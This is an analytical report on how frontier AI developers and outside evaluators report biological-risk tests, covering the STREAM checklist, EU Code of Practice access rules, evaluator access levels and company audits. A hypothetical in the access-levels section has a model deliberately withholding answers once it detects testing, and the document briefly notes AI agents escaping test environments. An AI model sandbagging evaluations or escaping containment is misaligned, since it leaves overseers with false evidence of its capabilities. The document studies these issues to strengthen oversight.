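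The same test seldom gives strong evidence both for and against a capability. In another invented example from STREAM, a score below 60% is strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting skill, because beginners with a science degree reach 60% and the questions are easier than real laboratory work. A score of 60% or more is only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and would call for further tests.

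For example, suppose that 5% of models with the dangerous capability and 50% of models without it would score below 60%, and that a particular model is equally likely to have the capability or lack it. If it scores below 60%, the chance that it has the capability falls from 50% to about 9% (0.05 / 0.55). If it scores 60% or more, the chance rises only to about 66% (0.95 / 1.45).

A rule-out claim also depends on how hard the evaluator tried to elicit the capability. If half of models had the capability, and refusals and poor prompts pushed 30% of those and 60% of the others below the threshold, a model with a low score would still have a one-in-three chance of being capable. A reader therefore needs the details of elicitation to judge a rule-out threshold.

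### Elicitation, uncertainty and human baselines

The three elicitation criteria cover which version of the model the evaluator tested, which safeguards were active, and what the evaluator did to bring out the model's full capability. At a minimum, a report must describe the prompts, how the evaluator generated and selected answers, and any tools or supporting software. Full credit requires much more detail, including limits on time or text length and, where possible, example prompts.

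An invented table in STREAM shows how much these choices can matter. The same model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% when it has extra software and resources and the evaluator picks the best of five attempts. If the 60% rule-out threshold applied to that test, the first result would clear the model but the second would not. For full credit, the detailed scoring guide requires evaluators to state whether the report includes the most worrying score they obtained under any conditions. They must also say whether they checked if test questions had leaked into the model's training data.

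Removing safeguards does not always raise a model's score. STREAM cites OpenAI's report on o1, in which the version with safeguards outscored the version without them (the "helpful-only" version) on two chemical or biological tests. The training that stops a model from refusing may have damaged its performance. A helpful-only score may therefore understate what a model can do, so reports should give results for both versions.

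The standard lets evaluators choose which measure of uncertainty to report. Its model answer is an average of 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. Elsewhere it gives the same average with a standard deviation of 8.2 points. Dividing 8.2 by the square root of ten and multiplying by 1.96 gives about 5.1 points, so variation between runs accounts for nearly all of the interval's 5.2-point margin. Like SecureBio's margins, the interval leaves out uncertainty from the choice of questions, which alone would give a margin of about 14 points in either direction on a test of 48 questions marked right or wrong. A report could copy this example, earn full marks and still make its result look far more precise than it is.

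For a human baseline, STREAM requires the number of participants, their qualifications, their scores, how long they had and what they could consult. Full credit also requires details of how the evaluator recruited and motivated them. Poorly motivated or hurried experts produce a low baseline, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. In the invented example, 15 specialists had eight hours and earned $200 an hour plus bonuses for high scores.

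A report without a human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison for the model's score. Comparing with earlier models is easiest, but STREAM warns of a "ratcheting" effect. If each new model is only slightly better than the last, every report can describe a small change while the absolute level of capability becomes alarming.

### A redacted question and an outsider's word

Developers may object that some of this information is hazardous or commercially sensitive. STREAM suggests redacting part of the material or having an independent party vouch for it.

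Redaction suits the criterion that requires an example question and answer. The standard's example is an invented question about altering a pathogen. Bracketed labels replace the names of the organism and the trait, but the reader can still see what the answer must cover and what kind of laboratory it assumes. The sample answer replaces each hazardous passage with a note of its type and length, such as four protocol steps of about 600 words. A final sentence places the question at the 54th percentile for difficulty and describes its level of detail as typical of the test.

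This shows readers that the test requires long, structured answers instead of recalled facts, but they can't tell whether the sample answer is correct. The percentile compares the question's difficulty only with that of others in the same test, so a question of middling difficulty could be easy for any biology student if the whole test is easy. Reporting the share of experts who answered it correctly would be more useful and no more hazardous.

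When redaction would remove too much, the developer can give the details to an independent party, such as a government institute, and include that party's statement, called an attestation, in the model report. An attestation earns the same credit as publishing the details, and Reed and colleagues graded reports accordingly. They suggest using attestations for elicitation methods, some of which the Frontier Model Forum would also keep from the public. A third party could confirm that the evaluator followed good practice without revealing how to get hazardous answers from the model.

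STREAM does not specify what a third party's attestation must contain, and its requirements vary. It recommends in one place that the third party's statement appear in the report, but a footnote allows developers to omit details about defeating safeguards if they have shared them with at least one third party. An institute that writes "we received the prompts" confirms only that the prompts exist. Readers have a reason to believe the score if the institute has also read the prompts and judges that they were a serious attempt to bring out the model's capability.

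A useful attestation would therefore name the material reviewed, the reviewers and the question they tried to answer. The reviewers would also have to be free to reach a negative conclusion. If the developer decides whether an attestation appears, readers will see only favourable ones, and a missing attestation could mean that nobody asked for one or that the reviewer was unimpressed. The developer could avoid this by naming the reviewer before the review begins and letting the reviewer publish separately. Government institutes would also have to identify the models they had examined.

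### What would have changed the conclusion

The last group of criteria covers how a developer uses scores to reach a decision. A report must state its conclusion about the model's capability or risk and what the developer did as a result. For full credit, it must show which tests mattered most. It must also disclose how long the safety team had to consider the results before release.

The falsification criterion is the most demanding in this group. The report must describe what results would have led to a higher risk rating and, for full credit, whether the developer recorded this in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. Without a description of such results, a developer can treat any result as compatible with the rating it wanted.

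STREAM illustrates the criterion with five conditions, any three of which would raise the model's rating. One is that AI improves novices' results by at least 30 percentage points. That is a high threshold. Active Site designed its laboratory trial around a rise from about 19% to 40%, which would not meet it. So a developer can satisfy the criterion with conditions that no realistic study would meet, but once it publishes them, outsiders can see that they are too demanding.

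Reports must also state whether any notable uncertainties or disagreements arose. In the invented example, three of eight safety staff objected to the proposed rating, while a panel of three outside experts supported it two to one. The company kept the rating but agreed to retest the model sooner. A report that describes such a dispute still gets full credit. If nobody disagreed, the report must say so and explain how the company would have handled a dispute. Readers cannot verify that nobody disagreed, but the claim is specific enough that a former employee could contradict it if it were false.

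### Three model reports from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues graded OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published between April and June 2025. STREAM did not yet exist, so the companies could not have written their reports to satisfy it. The three reports were among the most detailed available, and some other developers had published too little to compare, so the grades probably overstate the quality of reporting across the industry.

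For most tests, two analysts graded the report separately and wrote down their reasons. Only one analyst made the initial assessment of the Gemini report, because time was limited. All three authors then met to settle disagreements, by consensus where possible and occasionally by majority vote. The team sent its draft grades to each company's safety staff and considered their objections before finalising the grades.

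The team also recorded the best grade that any of the companies' tests received on each criterion. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one test met the criterion partly or fully, and for eight of those 16, at least one test met it fully. No test met any of the remaining seven criteria, even partly.

The figure of 16 is for a hypothetical report combining the best features of all three, and the actual reports did much worse. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for its open-ended version of ProtocolQA, a test about faulty laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's highest count for any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. These counts include criteria that were only partly met, so a report may omit important details even on criteria it is counted as meeting.

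The pattern supports the view of Reed and colleagues that the companies could improve with little effort by copying one another. For the Virology Capabilities Test, Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals but no human baseline, while the other two companies gave the baseline but no labelled intervals. These disclosures showed that publishing either item was practical.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, not with human experts. Its chart shows that the new model was somewhat better than its predecessors, which can hide from readers how capable it is in absolute terms. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published studies, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error of their scores on the other three. One of the expert scores came from a harder version of the test, so that comparison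 may be slightly off.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, reached a different conclusion about this report. In a November 2025 comparison of eight developers, it said the biological and chemical section of Google DeepMind's report included human and expert baselines. Reed and colleagues' finding is more credible because they examined each test separately, redrew the company's chart and gave Google DeepMind a chance to object. Readers can disagree even about what a report contains when one checks each test and another summarises a whole section.

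Anthropic's report includes a test with 33 private questions about biological weapons and the steps involved in making them, but it gives no example question. According to Reed and colleagues, readers cannot tell whether the questions require a model to recall facts or to reason and plan, or whether a good answer is a broad summary or precise technical details. A high score would be much more worrying if the questions required planning or precise details.

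Publishing a single redacted question would resolve much of this. OpenAI had already done so in its 2024 study of AI and biological threats, so it is practical.

The three reports had seven gaps in common, three of which were example questions, a full description of elicitation, and concrete conditions that would have changed the conclusion. The companies may have had good reasons for some of these omissions, since elicitation methods can be both hazardous and commercially valuable. Leaving out the conditions that would have changed the conclusion is harder to defend on those grounds. OpenAI already had "indicative thresholds" for internal use, and Anthropic had published thresholds for individual tests, but readers had no account of how the results would combine into a higher rating.

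Reed and colleagues accept that developers may prefer to weigh the evidence as a whole instead of following a formula. They propose that a company publish an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk, which it could revise if new information emerged. This seems a fair compromise, because the company has to explain any departure from its published expectations but isn't bound by a rule that proves mistaken.

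### Six criteria applied to SecureBio's GPT-5.5 report

STREAM is meant for outside evaluators as well as developers, so it can be applied to SecureBio's account of GPT-5.5. The table applies six criteria to the part about the Virology Capabilities Test. The grades are an unofficial illustration, and neither SecureBio nor the STREAM team assigned them.

| Criterion | What SecureBio's text provides | Grade |
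|---|---|---|
| Scores that would rule a capability in or out | None | Not met |
| Example question and answer | None | Not met |
| Safeguards active during the test | Content filter off, no refusals | Met |
| Uncertainty and number of runs | ± 0.3 points, at least 10 runs | Unclear |
| Description of the human experts | The model beat all of them, but their number and recruitment are missing | Not met |
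| Results that would have changed the conclusion | None | Not met |

The grade for uncertainty depends on what "±" means, which SecureBio does not explain alongside the score. The report earns full credit if it is a standard error, but none if it is a confidence interval, because the minimum requires the report to state the confidence level.

The missing description of the experts shows the effect of the single-document rule. SecureBio's staff helped create the test, and other publications describe the experts and how long they had. Copying two or three sentences from those publications into the report would satisfy most of the criterion. The report does mention that experts often answered only some of the questions, a detail STREAM requires elsewhere.

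The other gaps are more serious. SecureBio concluded that the model's potential to help experts plan remained a critical consideration, but it did not say what result would have led it to a milder conclusion. It might reply that an evaluator has no reason to set thresholds because OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable. Even so, SecureBio could have given the threshold for its own conclusion.

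Two SecureBio staff members co-wrote STREAM, and the GPT-5.5 report came out about eight months after the standard. SecureBio knew the criteria well but still left several unmet, which suggests that lack of awareness is not the only obstacle. A brief account of a one-week assessment may not have room for everything, so there is a case for publishing a fuller report alongside it, as SecureBio later did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

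### What a STREAM grade leaves out

STREAM grades the reporting of a test, not its quality. A developer could run a badly designed test, describe every flaw and earn a perfect score. Michael Richter's practice of scoring chatbots by how many numbers their answers contained, for example, would lose few points for clarity. STREAM acknowledges this and warns against using grades to judge whether a model is safe. A good grade means a knowledgeable reader has enough information to find the test's flaws, so its value depends on someone looking for them.

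Version 1 is also designed for benchmarks, so Reed and colleagues ignored red-teaming and uplift trials, including the uplift trial in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. The grades therefore leave out some of the most direct evidence on whether a model could help someone do harm.

An appendix to STREAM offers preliminary advice on uplift trials, based on interviews with people who had run them. It recommends that researchers define "novice", describe participants' experience with AI, and explain how they prevented the comparison group from using it. Such use is getting harder to prevent, because search engines now include AI features and the internet contains more AI-written text. Many interviewees also considered paper-only tasks a highly dubious substitute for realistic ones. Their doubts apply to several of the best-known studies, including RAND's study of attack plans.

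None of the 28 criteria covers who paid an outside evaluator or who could edit its findings. A report must give the affiliations of the people who designed a test and, if the developer helped create it, what the developer did. These details are useful, but they don't show whether the developer had the right to approve the text. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's minimum disclosures do include potential conflicts of interest.

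The standard's origins call for some caution, because four of its eight authors worked for SecureBio or METR, which evaluate models for developers. Such organisations stand to gain if developers need more outside testing and attestations. The people with the most experience of testing were also setting expectations for their clients and themselves. Even so, most of the criteria would be sensible whoever had proposed them.

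The three people who graded the model reports also co-wrote STREAM. They knew what each criterion was meant to achieve, which probably made their grades more faithful to the standard, but graders who had not helped write it might have reached different grades. Reed and colleagues concede that reasonable observers could disagree with some of the grades.

When experts grade a model's answers, STREAM requires the report to state how closely they agreed, and gives full credit only if the report includes a statistic. Neither paper's main text gives such a statistic for the people who applied STREAM itself, although five people tried the draft and two analysts graded most of the tests separately. Publishing how often the two analysts chose the same grade before they met would have shown how much the results depended on who was grading.

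### Revision, adoption and the reports of 2026

*STREAM (ChemBio)* describes its checklist as a starting point that is expected to be updated. In January 2026, GovAI's web page for the paper mentioned no later version, and no major developer appears to have publicly committed to following the checklist. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, written mostly by current and former Amazon staff, cites STREAM, but the citation does not show that Amazon follows the checklist when reporting its tests.

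Official guidance may be more influential. NIST, the US standards agency, took comments until March 31, 2026 on a draft guide to running automated benchmarks. The draft covers AI models generally and is for developers, companies that use their models, and outside evaluators. It could encourage some of the same habits among people who might not read a standard written for biology and chemistry.

There also seems to be no published STREAM assessment of a 2026 model report, so it is unclear whether reporting has improved since spring 2025. The closest later comparison, by the Future of Life Institute, did not use STREAM. The institute found fairly detailed biological testing sections from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a shorter one from xAI that named its benchmarks. Meta mentioned tests for its Llama 4 model but gave no methods, and the institute listed no biological or chemical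 tests for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Reporting therefore varied much more among these developers than among the three reports that Reed and colleagues graded.

The thresholds in OpenAI's 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol are closer to falsification conditions than anything in the 2025 reports, but the report would lose credit on two of the more basic criteria, uncertainty and model version, for how it presents SecureBio's scores. The 2026 report on Beam from Reflection AI, a much smaller developer, does better on the criteria for the number of questions and the scoring method.

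Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed. These two reports are consistent with that, but they are a small sample, and each does well on different criteria. Repeating the 2025 comparison on the same three companies' latest reports would be a better test, particularly if the graders had not helped write the standard.

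## Rules on access and disclosure for outside evaluators

STREAM is voluntary, so a developer that leaves out an example question or a margin of error breaks no rule. Governments have begun to impose some duties, and the most detailed rules on outside evaluators are in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts chosen by the European Commission led the drafting of the code's safety and security chapter. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text.

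The Code of Practice describes how developers can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Signing is optional, and developers may show compliance in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The chapter covers only the most advanced general-purpose models, so models trained solely on gene or protein sequences probably fall outside it. Developers that sign must assess every covered model for the risk that it enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.

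### When a developer must bring in outsiders

Before putting a covered model on the European market, a developer that has signed must test it internally and have qualified, independent outsiders test it. The chapter allows two exceptions.

One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. It must score no higher on short benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and the developer must not foresee a materially different route to harm. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains three sizes of model together, shows that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to a smaller one.

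This is reasonable for a smaller version of the same model. For a successor, the answer could depend on which benchmarks the developer chooses. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored only slightly higher than GPT-5.5 on the Virology Capabilities Test but much higher on World-Class Bio.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes this exception as covering models "already proven comparably safe", which overstates what the developer must prove. A model that was on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025 can serve as the reference, even if no outsider has ever tested it, as long as the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

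The other exception applies when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The developer must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception would be hard to justify in biology, because SecureBio and several government institutes already do these evaluations.

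The chapter defines an independent evaluator as one with no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. An evaluator can meet this definition and still have an interest in pleasing the developer. Accenture, which Anthropic has hired as an evaluator, is so large that it may not depend on Anthropic at all, but their joint business group gives it a reason to keep Anthropic happy. A small non-profit that received most of its income from one developer would be more likely to fail the definition.

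### What evaluators, the regulator and the public receive

Evaluators must get adequate access, information, time and resources. Where appropriate, access includes a helpful-only version of the model, the reasoning the model writes before it answers, and its internal calculations. Information can include relevant training data and past test results. The chapter gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most tests. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for six weekdays. This does not prove a breach, because the 20-day figure is only an example and OpenAI may also have relied on other evaluators.

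After release, a separate rule requires the developer to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. The developer must also publish criteria for choosing among applicants. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain conditions, and it may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is "exceptionally necessary". The rule on testing before release contains no such limit.

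The chapter's example of an exceptional case is a finding whose disclosure would materially increase the risk. A developer could claim this about many biological findings, and the chapter doesn't specify who would settle a disagreement.

Most of the evidence goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

| | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | All that are relevant to the risk, with methods, scoring and elicitation | High-level description |
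| Examples | At least five random inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more on request | None required |
| Outside evaluators | Their available reports, the access they had, and reasons for choosing them or for having none | No specific requirement |
| Permitted redactions | Only those that national security law requires | Those that protect safeguards or sensitive commercial information |
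| Timing | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the developer sends an interim report | No deadline |

The random examples would address one of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found in model reports, but only for the regulator. If a developer had wrongly scored one answer in ten, five examples would include at least one mistake only about 41% of the time, so the AI Office's right to ask for more is important.

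Developers must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls these summaries a significant improvement on current practice, though it argues that full reports with the dangerous details removed would be better. The rule is an improvement for companies that publish nothing about safety tests, but it adds little to what readers know about models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which already publish more than a high-level description.

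### What changed in August 2026

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, which could give a few outside specialists access that a developer had refused them.

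The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. Some of the requests included questions about independent external evaluations. If the information it gathers is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

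In November, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing their answers, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She announced no findings about external evaluation. The Commission had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, about AI agents that had escaped from test environments rather than about biology.

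The AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most advanced models and test them adversarially, but its preamble treats independent external testing as one option. The clear requirement for external testing is in the voluntary Code, so a company that has not signed it could argue that its internal tests are enough. Virkkunen described the use of external experts as an obligation under the Act, which is more definite than the Act's text.

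The AI Office also has few people to check what companies send. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter had called for 100 staff in the AI safety unit. Virkkunen acknowledged that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, so even a regulator with legal powers benefits from outsiders who are free to publish.

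### Three levels of access

The Code leaves developers to work out what "adequate" and "appropriate" access mean for a given test. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to make these terms more concrete in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* by separating access to the model, information about it, and time.

Charnock and colleagues divide access to the model into three kinds. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model questions and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and lets the evaluator train the model further. White-box access lets the evaluator fully inspect and alter the model's internal calculations. They combine these kinds of access with the amount of information and time an evaluator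 gets to define three access levels, AL1 to AL3.

A hypothetical test shows why the level of access matters. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions about virology troubleshooting. The public version refuses many of them and gets 25 right. Removing refusals and filters yields 15 more correct answers, and further training yields another 12. The model withholds the last 8 because it detects that it is being tested.

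| Access | What the evaluator can use | Correct answers | What the evaluator may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public version | The same product as any user | 25 | Knowledge hidden by refusals and filters |
| AL1 | Helpful-only version, filters off, written reasoning, basic information, at least 20 business days | 40 | Knowledge that prompts alone do not bring out |
| AL2 | Also further training, word probabilities and detailed accounts of the developer's own tests | 52 | Deliberate failure that persists after training |
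| AL3 | Also internal calculations, full internal reports and details of the training data, with more than 20 business days | Up to 60 | Errors in the answer key, and whether a person could act on the answers |

If the evaluator treated 50 correct answers as a warning sign, a test at AL1 would miss that sign. The real differences may be much smaller, as SecureBio found when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on ReproBAIT. White-box methods may also fail to expose a model's deliberate underperformance.

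Deeper access can also correct an exaggerated result. Details of the training data might show that the developer trained the model on some of the test questions. Word probabilities make some scores more precise. If a model has a 30% chance of choosing the right answer to a question, ten attempts estimate that chance with a standard error of about 14 percentage points. If the model answers without reasoning first, the word probabilities give the chance directly.

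Charnock and colleagues regard AL1 as the minimum under the Code, though they accept that the Code is open to interpretation. On their reading, SecureBio's access to GPT-5.5, which lasted a week and did not include a helpful-only version, fell short of that minimum. They found no company that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days of access, and no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

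More access also creates more ways for information to leak. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design to a competitor, and evaluators who work for several developers may carry knowledge from one to another. In biology there is also a risk of physical harm, because a malicious evaluator could misuse a helpful-only model, and a set of training examples that brings out dangerous knowledge could itself be an information hazard.

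Charnock and colleagues think companies can contain most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts, recording what they do and showing them sensitive documents only on site. Their argument is persuasive for AL2, since developers have already offered most of its elements to someone. It is less persuasive for AL3, which may need privacy technology that is still too slow and cumbersome for wide use. Short evaluations also limit how useful access is, because an evaluator with only a few days cannot study many internal documents or retrain a model with care.

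### Who decides what to test

In August 2026, SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* said that in the United States, access varies by developer, companies often define the scope of testing themselves, and nothing ensures that developers act on what evaluators find. The European Code requires a developer to explain to the AI Office whether and how outside evaluators influenced its decision to release a model.

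An evaluation's scope can determine its result before testing begins. If a developer asks only whether its public product refuses dangerous requests, the evaluation will test the product's safeguards but not the model's underlying capability, as SecureBio's DNA-screening test of GPT-5.6 Sol illustrated.

Developers have reasons to limit outside evaluators' access. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors only the information they need, and only after they have shown they can protect it. It also points out that repeating a developer's tests takes substantial time and computing power, that some methods depend on trade secrets, and that few organisations can carry out assessments rigorously and securely.

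These are good reasons to control how evaluators handle a model, especially a helpful-only one, but weaker reasons to let the developer choose the questions. The Forum recognises a type of assessment in which the outsider selects the methods, although it expects developers to decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders. The European chapter protects evaluators' freedom to reach their own conclusions but does not specify who chooses the tests. A fairer division would let the developer set the security conditions and the evaluator choose tests within them. The evaluator's report could then list any test the developer refused.

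SecureBio wants the US government to require independent biological evaluations of any model it buys or uses, and to offer liability protection to developers that submit to testing and address the risks found. This protection would need a rule on the scope of testing, because otherwise a developer could qualify with a narrow test that was unlikely to find anything.

### From testing a model to auditing a company

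*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders should examine a developer as well as its models. It proposes audits in which independent experts would use confidential information to verify the developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards.

They do not think public transparency can do this alone. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep many details confidential, and interpreting those details often takes expertise. Published information also seldom lets a reader check whether a company softened or withheld bad results. In biology, for example, a developer might test five checkpoints for virology knowledge and report only the least capable. Readers of its model report could not detect this, but an auditor with the complete test logs could.

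Four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, describe how much confidence an audit can support.

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mainly reaches conclusions about a particular system.
- **AAL-2** involves more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
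- **AAL-3** would require auditors to take still less for granted, but is not yet feasible.
- **AAL-4**, also not yet feasible, would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

An auditor at AAL-1 might confirm that a biological test score matches the logs the developer supplied. At AAL-2, the auditor might also check independently that the tested checkpoint was the one the developer released. SecureBio had to trust the developer on this point for GPT-5.6 Sol. The assurance levels measure something different from Charnock and colleagues' access levels, because an evaluator with extensive access can still depend too much on the developer for others to rely on the evaluator's verdict.

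For that reason, Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and for a separate body to hold auditors to account. They also want auditors or companies to publish summarised or redacted reports. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that already evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could benefit from demand for audits. The paper's case against relying on transparency alone is still sound, but it doesn't justify developers withholding harmless details, such as the number of runs, that readers could check without an auditor.

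### Laws and promises in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, including help with biological weapons. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. The law does not require them to use any, so a developer could lawfully report that it used none.

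SB 53 requires a developer that redacts material to describe what kind it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and to keep the full version for five years. The European chapter has no equivalent rule for public summaries. Illinois will require audits from 2028, so it is not yet known how much outsiders will learn from them. Virginia has ordered a study of a voluntary scheme in which expert bodies would check AI systems and give those that pass a seal of approval.

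In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. On September 29, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court.

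Anthropic has since named some of its evaluators, but the October dispute shows that the September promises did not settle who has editorial control. The public gains little from an embedded evaluator's deeper access if the company can veto the report.

### What an outside researcher can do with these rules

Suppose a university virologist doubts a developer's claim that its new model could not help novices with dangerous work. In Europe, the AI Office could read the full report, ask for more sample answers and order its own evaluation. The virologist would have only the public summary. The AI Office could not freely share what it received, because the EU AI Act protects confidential information.

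The virologist's best option is the Code's rule on access after release. If the developer accepted the application, the virologist could run a new test on the version with the fewest safeguards and would have some protection when publishing the result. A different result would come when the model was already on the market. It would cast doubt on the developer's claim but might not reveal what had gone wrong, since the original questions and answers would remain secret.

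Biologists may still hesitate, because the protection against retaliation does not cover evaluators who intentionally use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety. Testing a helpful-only model can mean asking it for hazardous information, and the chapter does not explain when doing so would lose protection. A developer could remove much of this uncertainty by agreeing on the tests in writing beforehand, as long as it could not exclude a test just because the result might be embarrassing.

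The European rules therefore help the regulator much more than outside virologists, while California's give outsiders a little more public information but no access. The AI Office could narrow the gap between the regulator and outsiders without releasing biological details by publishing, for each model, who evaluated the biological risk, how long they had, whether they used a helpful-only version, and whether the developer relied on an exception.
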